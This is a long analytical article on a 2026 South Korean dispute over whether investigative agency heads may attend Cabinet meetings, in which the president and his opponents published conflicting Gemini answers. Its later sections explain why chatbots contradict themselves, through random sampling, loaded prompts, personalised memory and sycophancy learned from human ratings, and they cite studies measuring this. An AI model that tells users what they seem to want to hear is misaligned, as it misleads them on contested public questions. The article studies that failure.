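Lee's most direct reply was that keeping investigators out of public meetings does not make them neutral. He made this argument on 22 October and developed it the following week. Yang Bu-nam, a Democratic Party lawmaker, made the same argument at the audit. He said prosecutors had never sat in on a Cabinet meeting in 78 years, yet they failed to protect their independence and lost their office as a result. In his view, independence depends on whether the president and the agency heads respect it and whether laws and institutions guarantee it.

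The history cannot show that absence was useless, because for most of that time there was no regular attendance to compare it with. Yang's appeal to institutions can also support absence, since a rule or custom that keeps investigators at a distance is itself an institution that might guarantee independence when the people in charge do not respect it.

The reply about openness is more persuasive. Lee argued that it was better to share the government's direction in a public meeting than separately. Lee Hae-sik, another Democratic lawmaker, supported him at the audit by citing two cases of pressure behind closed doors, over a search connected with the Sewol ferry disaster under President Park Geun-hye and over the investigation of a marine's death under Yoon. Neither case required the prosecutor general to attend Cabinet meetings, which weakens the argument that staying away from them protects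 investigators.

The regulations also support this argument by requiring a written record, which Lee did not mention in his reported remarks. A secretary must keep minutes of every Cabinet meeting, and the interior minister must report them to the president and send them to everyone who attended. An improper instruction at a meeting would therefore leave a written record in several offices as well as a broadcast, while a telephone call leaves neither.

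But public meetings do not replace private contact. Lee can meet the SCIA chief on camera on Tuesday morning and still call him that evening. His promise not to direct specific cases does not cover private conversations about anything else. If he announced that he would deal with the two agency heads only in minuted meetings, his argument would be much stronger, and critics would find it hard to explain why they preferred the old arrangement.

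Sung also said on 22 October that Cabinet meetings never deal with the direction of individual investigations or prosecutions. He complained about a newspaper's headline that the president was directing investigations through the Cabinet, and asked whether telling agencies to crack down on white-collar crime and corruption by the powerful amounted to that. In the ordinary sense it does not, but his assurance about individual cases is harder to accept because Lee ordered in the summer that the team investigating the ballot shortage be enlarged.

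Sung also gave a practical reason for attendance, arguing that social problems involve many interests and every ministry and agency has to work on them together, which is why all the outer agencies now come to Cabinet meetings. This makes sense for some of the SCIA's work, since investigators of large frauds may notice a gap in the rules long before the financial regulator does, and a Cabinet meeting is a reasonable place to report it. The argument makes less sense for the Prosecution Service, because few, if any, ministries should help decide whether to charge someone.

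Lee last replied that supervision is his responsibility as well as his right. On 22 October, he wrote that every agency answers to the president and the prime minister, whether it prosecutes crimes or forecasts the weather. There is a serious democratic argument for this view. An agency that can raid homes and ruin careers needs oversight, and voters cannot remove a prosecutor general but can punish a president who lets one abuse power. Many South Koreans also thought that the old prosecutors' office had answered to nobody.

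Lee's argument does not explain why that supervision requires attendance at Cabinet meetings. Lee Jong-hoon, a political commentator, told iNews24 that he saw the whole affair as a show of force, meant as a message to the opposition and to hardliners in President Lee's own camp. Choi Jin, who heads an institute on presidential leadership, took it as part of a wider effort to break up entrenched ways of governing. Neither can know what the president was thinking. But if attendance sends any political message, the officials who attend are helping to send it, which heads of investigative agencies, more than anyone, should avoid.

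The regulations already contain a compromise. The paragraph on outer agencies is written for occasional use, letting the chair call in an agency head when he thinks it necessary in connection with that agency's work. The SCIA chief could come only when the Cabinet discusses his agency's staffing or a new law on financial crime. The head of the Prosecution Service would come rarely, and the police chief quite often. If Lee prefers permanent seats for all of them, he can propose an amendment adding them to the list in Article 8. The State Council would have to deliberate on the amendment, but the National Assembly would not have to consent to it. The new practice would at least have a written rule behind it.

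## The opposite answers that opponents and a newspaper obtained

Lee posted Gemini's answer on the morning of 21 October. By early afternoon, Edaily had reported that Na Kyung-won, a PPP lawmaker, had asked Gemini a question and got the opposite answer. Two more PPP politicians and the Chosun Ilbo soon reported their own Gemini answers about attendance. Most of these answers were milder than the headlines suggested. They contained warnings that attendance could look bad or should not be regular, but neither warning contradicts Lee's claim that the law allows it.

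### What each of them asked

The table gives the questions and answers as Yi, 凤凰网 and Wikitree's *이재명 대통령 'AI 답변' 논란에...오늘 청와대가 밝힌 입장* (2026) reported them.

| Who asked | Question, as far as it is known | Gemini's answer, as reported | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na Kyung-won | Unknown | Presidential supervision could threaten the neutrality of investigations | A response Na shared, probably on 21 October |
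| Na Kyung-won | About the SCIA chief's attendance; exact wording unknown | Attendance is inappropriate, infringes constitutional values and is grounds for impeachment | Na's account on SBS radio, 22 October |
| Kim Jae-won | Could the attendance of the SCIA or police chief damage public trust in the fairness, neutrality and independence of investigations? | Attendance alone is enough to create the impression that independence is wavering; it calls for extra safeguards and caution | Audio at a PPP leadership meeting, 22 October |
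| Yoon Sang-hyun | About the SCIA chief's participation; exact wording unknown | Regular attendance is inappropriate | A National Assembly audit, probably on 22 October |
| Chosun Ilbo | Is it right to have the heads of investigative bodies, such as the Prosecution Service and the SCIA, attend Cabinet meetings? | This is uncommon under the Cabinet meeting regulations, and in principle such heads are not among those who attend | The newspaper's own report, by 25 October |

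Kim Jae-won, a member of the PPP's Supreme Council, the party's leadership body, played the council about three minutes of a spoken conversation with Gemini. He is the only one known to have let people hear both his question and the answer, whereas Lee did not publish his question.

But Kim's question was leading. Kim named three things that attendance might harm and asked only whether harm was possible. It is hard to answer "no" to that question about almost any disputed government practice. If Lee had asked whether keeping the agency heads out of public meetings could weaken democratic control, he would probably have got a "yes" too.

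The answer was also more careful than Kim's use of it. The passage Wikitree quotes is a warning about appearances. It describes an investigator's presence at a meeting of the most powerful person in the country as enough to invite the misunderstanding (*ohae*) that independence is wavering. The answer then recommended safeguards and a cautious approach, advice that would also suit a practice that is going to continue.

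Kim then asked Gemini whether it should be president itself if Lee was going to govern by consulting it. Gemini replied that AI cannot take over the work of government or make responsible judgments, and 서울신문 based its headline on that reply. Kim then told Lee to stop using Gemini to pass off empty claims as the truth. Neither of Gemini's replies supports that accusation, because neither addresses whether Lee had described the law correctly.

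News1's *野, 우수 최고위원에 '제미나이' 선정…"당당하게 할 말 해"* (2026) reports that the PPP jokingly named Gemini and Kim jointly as its outstanding Supreme Council member of the day. Jang Dong-hyeok, the party's leader, said the award was for speaking up with confidence. The joke suggests that the party valued the answer mainly for embarrassing Lee.

The answer Yoon Sang-hyun obtained is known only from the single sentence he gave at the audit. 이데일리 reported that a Gemini answer calling attendance inappropriate came up on 22 October, when the Legislation and Judiciary Committee audited the Prosecution Service, and this was probably the same occasion. The word "regular" in Yoon's version puts the answer close to the position of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and of Kim Yong-nam in Lee's own party.

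The Chosun Ilbo asked the most neutral of the known questions. Its question mentioned no harm or legal theory, although "right" can mean either lawful or wise. The question contained a small mistake: it counted the Prosecution Service among the investigative bodies after the reform had stripped prosecutors of their investigative powers. Gemini's answer repeated the mistake, a mild example of how an assumption in a question can end up in the answer. The wording is known here only through a Chinese translation, so no single word is strong evidence.

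That answer also gave only half of the rule, at least in the passage the newspaper chose. It was right that the agency heads do not attend by default, but it left out the chair's discretion to call them in, which Lee's answer had presented as a guarantee. Someone who read both answers would still have had to check the regulations to learn the rule.

### Where the answers contradict Lee's

None of the rival answers denies that the president supervises the two agencies. Two of them, the Chosun Ilbo's and the one Na described on the radio, could be read as denying that he may invite the agencies' heads. The Chosun Ilbo's answer leaves room for exceptions with the words "in principle", but the one Na described does not.

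The answers Kim and Lee got from Gemini are compatible on what the law permits, but they conflict on whether the objection to attendance has merit. The answer Lee posted dismissed it as sophistry. According to Kim's answer, attendance alone is enough to make people doubt an investigator's independence, and if so, those who object to it have a serious argument.

The phrase "unconstitutional obstinacy" is a less certain example, because Gemini may not have written it. Several newspapers attributed it to the chatbot on 21 October. The next day, according to Wikitree, an official in the presidential office said that the phrase was Lee's own judgment and that his post did not copy Gemini's answer wholesale. The office had a motive to play down the chatbot's part, since critics were accusing Lee of governing by AI. But it was better placed than the newspapers to know, so Gemini is less likely to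 have written the phrase than the early reports suggested.

This explanation helps Lee because it means he wrote his strongest claim himself, as a president should. But it also means that a post headed "I asked Gemini" mixed his words with the chatbot's so thoroughly that reporters could not tell them apart. Na and the others were comparing their answers with a text that Lee had edited to an unknown extent.

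Only the answer Na described on the radio directly contradicts Lee's. By her account, attendance infringes constitutional values and is grounds for impeachment, whereas according to Lee's answer, it accords with responsible constitutional government. Na's version is even harder to defend than Lee's. Article 65 of the Constitution allows the National Assembly to impeach a president who violates the Constitution or other laws in performing his duties, but the Cabinet meeting regulations allow Lee's invitation to the agency heads. "Constitutional values" is also a much looser standard than the text of the Constitution.

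As Yi describes it, the response Na shared was much more modest than the one she described on the radio. It warned about presidential supervision, which Lee would have over both agencies even if their heads never attended a Cabinet meeting. Either Na greatly overstated this response on the radio, or Gemini had given her two answers of very different strength.

### Na's charge of a biased question

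Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". She argued on SBS radio that AI keeps fitting its answers to the asker's leanings, and suggested that Lee had steered Gemini towards the answer he wanted. Choi Eun-seok, a PPP floor spokesman, made a similar complaint on KBS radio the same day.

The charge is plausible, because chatbots tend to agree with the view their user appears to hold, a tendency known as sycophancy, and Lee had announced his view eight days before he posted the answer. But Na had not seen Lee's prompt either. 凤凰网, relaying the Chosun Ilbo, reports that Lee asked whether the two agency heads can attend, which would be a neutral question and a narrower one than whether they should. However, this reads more like a reporter's paraphrase than Lee's actual prompt, so it is only weak evidence against the charge.

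Na's charge also applies to the answers she obtained. The press accounts don't give her exact questions, and by her own theory an answer that calls for Lee's impeachment may depend more on the PPP lawmaker who asked than on the law. The most charitable reading is that she was showing that she could get the opposite answer from the same chatbot, so Lee's answer settled nothing. That is a good argument, and one contrary answer is enough to make it, but it doesn't support colleagues who then treated Gemini's answers as evidence against attendance.

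The published answers can't show how often Gemini would side with Lee. An opposition politician who got an answer favourable to Lee had good reason to keep quiet or ask again. Suppose that only one answer in ten went against Lee and that twenty of his opponents asked once each. The chance that at least one of them would get an answer against him is still about 88 percent. The real proportion could be far higher than one in ten.

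The same applies to Lee, who may have published his first answer or his fifth. The Chosun Ilbo had less obviously partisan reasons for asking, but it too was choosing a passage for an article about criticism of the president. A fair test would have been to ask the same version of Gemini the same neutral question many times, each in a new conversation, and publish every answer. No such test appears in the accounts of these exchanges. It would have been easy to run, and the public would have learned more from it than from another contrary answer.

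### Lee's suspended criminal trials

Within hours of Lee's post, opponents turned to his own criminal cases. On the afternoon of 21 October, Lee Ki-in of the Reform Party dared the president to ask Gemini whether he should stand trial and to copy out that answer too, iNews24 reported. Jang Dong-hyeok asked Gemini a similar question and announced the result at the PPP's meeting the next morning.

Lee was a defendant in five criminal trials when he won the presidency in June 2025. Most concern corruption allegations, but the case that most directly threatens his office concerns election law. An appeal court had acquitted him of making false statements during his unsuccessful 2022 presidential campaign. In May 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court with a ruling that pointed to guilt. Days after Lee took office, the High Court postponed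 the new hearing indefinitely, citing Article 84 of the Constitution. His other trials also stopped.

Article 84 protects a sitting president from criminal charges, except for insurrection or treason. It does not mention trials that began before he took office. The Korean text uses *sochu* ("prosecution"), and lawyers disagree about whether this covers only bringing a charge or also pursuing it to a verdict.

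Lee's trials should have continued on the narrow reading, which has an obvious appeal because it would stop anyone from putting off a verdict by winning an election. The argument for the broad reading is that the article is meant to let a president govern without having to defend himself in court, and months of hearings would interfere with governing much more than an indictment would. The judges in effect followed the broad reading by postponing the trials, but they left the charges in place, so the trials can resume once Lee leaves office.

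Jang told his colleagues that he had asked Gemini what should be done about Lee's trial, and that it had answered that the trial should of course resume. His question, as iNews24 quotes it, was fairly open, but the "of course" in the answer skips the disagreement over Article 84 and goes against what the courts had done. A longer answer may have dealt with Article 84, but Jang reported only the conclusion, and the press accounts mention no recording or text of the kind Kim provided. He added that resuming the trial was the only answer the public wanted, a view he plainly had not needed Gemini to reach, just as Lee had not needed it to reach his.

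Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister who is now an independent lawmaker, shared an answer that Lee would ultimately have to stand trial. Yi groups him with Jang because both used Gemini to attack Lee over his cases. But Jang's answer was that the trial should resume, while Han's, at least as Yi reports it, is consistent with the postponement. Even on the broad reading, Article 84 protects a president only while he is in office.

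Han also argued, without relying on the chatbot, that a president must not direct investigations or indictments "even if you brought in Gemini's grandfather". Lee has promised not to direct specific cases, so the two are closer than Han's joke suggests. They still disagree about general instructions, such as telling the SCIA to pursue corruption by the powerful, and about whether Lee's promise is enough.

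The trials matter to attendance only because they create a conflict of interest for the head of the Prosecution Service. Whether they should resume now is a separate question for judges to decide. Jang's answer could be correct without giving the SCIA chief a reason to stay away from Cabinet meetings.

The argument about the trials continued into November without Gemini. The president's supporters saw the charges themselves as the scandal. The Korea Herald's *Justice minister nominee reiterates special counsel role over indictments against Lee* (2026) reported on 11 November that justice minister nominee Lee Yong-cheol had again addressed a special counsel investigation into whether the indictments were fabricated.

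Three days later, Han quarrelled on Facebook with Choi Min-hee, a member of the Democratic Party's Supreme Council, according to *한동훈 "우기면 추해"⋯최민희와 '李대통령·尹 재판' 놓고 SNS 설전* (김, 2026). Choi had reportedly told party members in private that Lee's election-law case was just like his predecessor Yoon Suk Yeol's. An appeal court had given Yoon a sentence heavy enough to void an election victory. Han gleefully agreed and argued that Lee's position was worse, because Yoon could still win in the Supreme Court, while the full Supreme Court had already ruled against Lee. Choi replied that the cases differed because an appeal court had convicted Yoon but acquitted Lee, and she called the Supreme Court's ruling against Lee contrived.

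Han had the stronger legal argument in this exchange, but he overstated it when he said an acquittal was impossible. A lower court must follow the Supreme Court's ruling when a case is sent back to it, unless new evidence changes the facts. Han's larger claim was that Lee will fall from power as soon as the trial opens. But the High Court has postponed that hearing under Article 84, and if its reading of the article holds, the trial will not open until Lee has left office.

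## Why one chatbot gives opposite answers

Lee and Na Kyung-won got opposite answers from Gemini within about a day of each other. Lee's answer described the case against attendance as sophistry, while Na's, by her account, described attendance as grounds for impeachment. This can happen without either politician manipulating the chatbot, because Gemini picks its words partly at random and builds on whatever the question assumes. Its training may also have made it more likely to agree with users, and it can draw on stored information about them.

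Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, attributes the conflict to different questions about the same issue. This probably explains much of the conflict, but two people can also get conflicting answers to the same question.

### Random choice of words

Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In an example from Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, "jelly" is more likely than "shoelace" to follow "peanut butter and". Always picking the most likely token produces dull writing, so the software sometimes picks a less likely one. Google warns that the same prompt may produce different responses.

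Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. Suppose an answer has reached the words "regular attendance is", and the model gives "appropriate" a probability of 70 percent and "inappropriate" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks between them with those probabilities. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, so "appropriate" rises to about 84 percent. At zero, it picks "appropriate" every time.

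An early choice like this can decide the whole answer, because each later word has to fit the words before it. After "inappropriate", the most likely continuation is a list of reasons against attendance. The finished text may sound equally confident either way, and the reader can't see that the choice was close.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully solve the problem. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions from real court cases. Each question gave the facts, the competing arguments and two parties, one of whom should win. When given the same question repeatedly at zero temperature, all three models sometimes changed the winner. A common explanation is that servers process many requests together and round their calculations slightly differently each time, which can change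 the answer when the decision is close.

Those models are now old, so the study can't show how often the Gemini of October 2026 would change its answer. But there are also reasonable arguments on both sides about whether agency heads should attend Cabinet meetings. The law on whether they may attend is much clearer, so a good model should vary less on that question.

Gemini's answers can also vary with the material it reads. According to Google's overview, last updated in July 2024, the app can use Google Search results when it drafts an answer. Lee got his answer before the controversy over his post began. Kim Jae-won presented his the next day, when there was much criticism of the president online. If Gemini searched the web for both answers, it may have found quite different pages, even for the same question.

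The people who published Gemini's answers may also have used different models. Google's *Release Notes* list two new ones, 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and 3.6 Flash in July, and users select a model from a menu in the app. None of these people is known to have named the model they used.

Two months before Lee's post, Metaxa and Engler (2026) described this problem in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They call chatbots dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. "Dynamic" covers random variation as well as changes that companies make to a model, sometimes without announcing them. "Embedded" means that the model sits inside other software, such as filters and search tools, which also affects what the user sees. A reader who knows only the chatbot's name therefore knows rather little about what produced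 a particular answer.

### The framing of the prompt

A prompt gives the model a subject, assumptions and often a task. The table shows three illustrative ways to ask about attendance. No one in the dispute is known to have used these prompts.

| Version | Prompt | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Does South Korean law allow the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service to attend Cabinet meetings, and what are the arguments for and against regular attendance? | The rule in the Cabinet meeting regulations, then both sides |
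| Favourable | The president supervises every central administrative agency. Explain why it is wrong to claim that the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service must not attend Cabinet meetings. | The president's legal powers and the case for openness |
| Hostile | The SCIA may have to investigate the president. Explain how seating its chief in front of him every week could threaten the agency's independence. | The risks of pressure, deference and public distrust |

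The factual statements in both the favourable and hostile prompts are true. The prompts lead to opposite answers because each contains facts that help one side and an instruction to argue only for that side. The favourable prompt also includes the weakest form of the objection, that the heads *must not* attend, which is easy to refute using the regulations. A good lawyer with the same instructions would write two equally one-sided briefs, but people who read a brief normally know what the client asked for.

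Google intends Gemini to work this way. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* promises a balanced presentation of divisive topics unless the user asks for a specific perspective. Gemini should write a letter arguing that lower taxes help communities if a user requests one, but give a range of views if a user asks for an opinion without stating their own.

Under this design, Lee's one-sided answer is consistent with a request for one side, but Gemini may have failed to provide the intended balance, or Lee may have shared only part of the reply. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a Washington Post analysis in which Gemini offered both left-leaning and right-leaning perspectives on controversial political topics. This makes a request for one side somewhat more likely, though a newspaper's test questions are a poor guide to how Gemini answers questions about a Korean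 constitutional dispute.

Han reports that Na's answer included a warning against justifying attendance by the president's supervisory power, which was Lee's argument. Na may therefore have given Gemini that argument and asked what was wrong with it, although Gemini could also have found the argument in the news.

The best recent measurement of framing comes from Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment, they kept the question the same but swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they built in opposing premises, so a question about immigration might mention either pressure on public services or economic growth. They scored each answer on a five-point scale from one political side to the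 other.

Opposing terms moved the answers apart by an average of 0.74 points across models and answer formats, and opposing premises moved them apart by 1.14. Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The figure was 4.2 percent for the three closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service.

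The study tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was fairly consistent on multiple-choice questions. Changing the terms made it switch sides in at most 0.9 percent of pairs. Opposing premises moved its answers by 0.34 points, too little to rule out chance under the stricter of the study's statistical tests. In free text, however, opposing premises moved the answers of all three closed models, including Gemini, by between 0.70 and 1.79 points.

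These results suggest that a loaded word or two would rarely reverse Gemini's answer about attendance, but that a user's premise could shift the answer considerably when Gemini writes at length, as it did for Lee. The free-text figures may overstate this effect, because an answer that merely discusses the premise can look like one that accepts it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worked only in English and used one of Google's lighter models, so the size of the effect in Korean is uncertain.

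In the same study, researchers ran each of these prompts five times, which gives a rough comparison with chance. Multiple-choice answers were generally consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself in 17.0 percent of cases with built-in premises, but no other model exceeded 8.7 percent with either kind of prompt. Free-text answers varied more. It is therefore quite possible for a chatbot to reverse itself when asked the same question twice, but opposing premises are the better first guess when two long answers contradict each other.

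### Sycophancy learned from ratings

Framing affects a chatbot's answer through the content of the question, regardless of who holds the view in it, whereas sycophancy depends on the view being the user's own. If Gemini were more likely to endorse a claim after "I think" than after "a columnist thinks" in an otherwise identical question, the difference would be sycophancy.

One possible source is the way companies train chatbots after the model has learned to predict text. Google's overview describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Google uses those choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers will score higher.

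A standard formula connects the scores with the choices. If *a* and *b* are two answers and r is the score, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to win. The chatbot's training then balances two aims, getting high scores and staying close to the model as it was before this stage. In the ideal case, the result is

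π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the earlier model gives answer *y*, and π(y) is the probability after training. The number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, so when β is small, the scores mostly determine π(y).

The following example does not describe Gemini's actual training. Suppose a user states an opinion, the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. The first formula gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the second formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The chance of agreeing rises from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

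A mild preference among raters thus becomes almost automatic agreement, but the result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the model would agree 60 percent of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred agreement. With β = 0.5, it would agree about 69 percent of the time. The example also assumes that the two answers differ only in agreement. If raters also reward accuracy, a correct answer that disagrees with the user can still get the higher score.

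*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism in general and proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high scores. Training amplifies a bias already in the scores, so the bias must come from somewhere else, such as the raters. In the paper's experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity here, so a larger β there means stronger training.)

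Their analysis also shows that the effect nearly disappears when the earlier model is almost certain of its answer. In the example above, a model that originally agreed once in a thousand times would end up agreeing about 5 percent of the time, rather than 98 percent. Sycophancy should therefore affect a model's answer more when the question is whether regular attendance is wise, which it could easily answer either way, than when the question is what Article 12(4) says.

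Shapira and colleagues find a similar effect when software generates several answers and shows the highest-scoring one. Gemini does roughly this, according to Google's overview. It drafts several responses, removes any that fail a safety check and ranks the rest by quality. If the ranking favours agreement even slightly, users are more likely to see a draft that agrees with them. Google does not publish the scores, so we don't know whether the ranking favours agreement.

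The assumption that raters like agreement has mixed support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, examined three public collections of human ratings. In many pairs of answers, both agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, raters chose it about 59 percent of the time in two collections, close to the example's 60 percent, but only about 52 percent in the third. With β = 0.1, the third collection's rate would raise a chatbot's chance of agreeing from 50 percent to about 73 percent.

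More importantly, raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which shows good judgment rather than a taste for flattery. This weakens the simple explanation that human raters taught chatbots to flatter. A model trained on these ratings might still wrongly learn that agreement itself earns a reward, but the study did not train one to test this.

Automated raters can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values because judges who held them tended to favour sycophantic answers. They then had an AI system write grading instructions based on those values. The instructions for "supportiveness", for example, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers trained some copies of a small model under these instructions and others under instructions that stressed the opposite values. The copies trained under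 the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the others. The difference is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen values likely to produce one.

How the user expresses an opinion may matter more than who the user is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions paired with correct or incorrect opinions worded in 21 ways. The strongest influences were how confidently the opinion was stated, whom it was attributed to, and whether the wording presented it as shared by the user and the model. Expertise, authority over the model and social pressure mattered little.

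If that holds for Gemini and for constitutional disputes, telling the chatbot he was the president would have had little effect on its answer. Lee could have influenced it more by stating confidently that his critics were wrong. Similarly, in the Meta study, before the researchers added any personal information, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2 percent of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent where the user seemed open to it. Lee had sounded very sure of his view on 13 October, but nobody outside his office knows how he presented it to Gemini.

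### What Gemini could know about its users

The Chosun Ilbo report that 凤凰网 relayed also included the criticism that Lee had quoted Gemini without considering that AI tailors its answers to the user. Gemini could do this by October 2026. In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google was starting to offer its "past chats" feature to free users around the world, except in Europe. The feature lets Gemini use earlier conversations to personalise later answers, without the user having to mention them. The rollout included South Korea.

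Google turned the feature on by default in Canada, according to its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, and in Britain in April, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The default was probably the same in South Korea. Google began renaming the feature "memories" in March, according to its release notes.

Users can also save information about themselves for Gemini to use in later chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as being an English teacher or wanting only vegetarian recipes. A politician could save an instruction to argue firmly or to be brief. Gemini usually labels answers that use saved information, although Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. The text Lee posted had no label, but he could have left it out when copying.

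Information from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Google Search is less likely to have influenced the answers. Google launched Personal Intelligence, the option that lets Gemini use this information, for paying American users in January 2026, with the connections off by default. PhoneArena's *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world* reports plans for a wider release, but it is unclear whether Lee could have used the option in Korean by October.

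Google had also extended Gemini's memory to its voice mode by June, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). If Kim Jae-won used that mode and had often asked about Lee's failings, his earlier questions could have affected the answer he played to his party's leadership.

In October, users had no easy way to check what Gemini had stored about them. Five days after Lee's post, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) described an unfinished settings page for such items. Until it was ready, the easiest way to check was to ask Gemini. On 10 November, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a new page that shows what the chatbot has stored about a user and lets the user correct it. Google officially offered the page only to paying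 adults in the United States, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

Several studies have tested whether such information makes chatbots more agreeable. In the largest experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, answered 3,298 prompts designed to elicit agreement. The researchers wrote each prompt for a specific fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference.

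All 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. The researchers call this experiment a stress test and warn against treating its figures as rates for ordinary users.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, passages from earlier chats, both or neither. Personal information worsened its measure of sycophancy by 61.7 percent on average, but the researchers had written the earlier chats to encourage personalisation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model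 and on what it has stored.

Information about a user's politics can change a chatbot's answer even when the user states no opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 American policy dilemmas, sometimes adding a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both. Models that readily shifted their answers toward a user's opinion did not necessarily do the same for a user's identity. When the prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The study did not test Gemini, but its results suggest that an account full of party business might slant a chatbot's answer even to a neutral question.

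In a similar experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told models about a user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. They excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from the analysis because it gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of the prompts. In the other models, stated ideology had by far the largest effect. Gemini's refusals may reflect Google's caution about politics, but because of them we lack a good measurement of how a user's politics affects Gemini's answers.

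### What the public record cannot separate in Lee's case

A request for a rebuttal, a stated opinion, earlier chats about the dispute or chance could have led to the answer Lee posted, alone or together. What he published does not show how much each contributed.

The framing of the question is the most likely main cause. Google designed Gemini to give both sides unless the user asks for one, and the experiments show that premises substantially affect long answers. But this is a judgment about what usually happens, so it is not evidence of what Lee typed and can't establish Na's charge that he deliberately steered the chatbot.

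It is harder to tell whether personalisation affected the answer Lee received. His remark to Demis Hassabis in April that Gemini sometimes missed the question suggests that he had used it before, so his account may well have contained earlier chats. But an aide could have asked the question on another account, or Lee could have turned memories off. Even his full prompt would not resolve the uncertainty, because Gemini can answer the same prompt differently on two accounts.

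Lee could still clear up part of the uncertainty by sharing a public link to the conversation, which Gemini lets users create. Google keeps a user's Gemini activity for 18 months by default, so the conversation of 21 October should survive until April 2028 if he was signed in and did not change the setting or delete the chat. The link would show the prompt, any earlier turns and whatever he left out of the post. It would probably settle the question of framing, but it could not show how often Gemini would have given the same answer.

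Similar details are missing for the rival answers. The framing of the question plainly contributed to Kim Jae-won's answer and is a weaker explanation for the Chosun Ilbo's, but neither Kim nor the newspaper is known to have used a fresh account. Comparing these answers with Lee's can't isolate a cause, because the question, the user, the time and possibly the model all differed.

### A test that could separate the causes

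A useful test would use seven prompts in Korean and change one thing at a time. Three would use the framings above, and the other four would form two pairs to detect sycophancy. In the first pair, one prompt would begin "I think the agency heads should attend" and the other "a columnist thinks the agency heads should attend", and both would then ask the neutral question. The second pair would state the opposite opinion in the same two ways.

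Testers would enter each prompt in three kinds of account: a new, empty one, one with earlier chats from a user who supports Lee's position, and one with earlier chats from a user who opposes it. Running every combination 100 times would produce 2,100 answers. The table shows how to read them.

| Possible cause | What to compare | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeats of one prompt in the empty account | The answers disagree with one another |
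| Framing | Neutral, favourable and hostile prompts in the empty account | The share of answers supporting attendance changes with the prompt |
| Sycophancy | The same opinion from the user and from a columnist | Gemini agrees more often when the opinion is the user's |
| Personalisation | The same prompt in the three kinds of account | The share changes with the account's history |

The number of repeats greatly affects what a test can detect. If Gemini gave a certain answer one time in ten, five repeats would miss it 59 percent of the time. With 100 repeats and an evenly split result, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect but not a small one.

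Testers would have to use the Gemini app, since the model available directly to programmers may lack the app's memory and other software. They should choose the same model from the menu each time and mix the prompts in random order over a day or two, so that a change in the news is not mistaken for an effect of framing. In the personalised accounts, they would also have to delete each test chat before starting the next, so that the accounts do not fill up with test chats. For the empty account, they could use Google's temporary chats, which are not saved to the user's activity.

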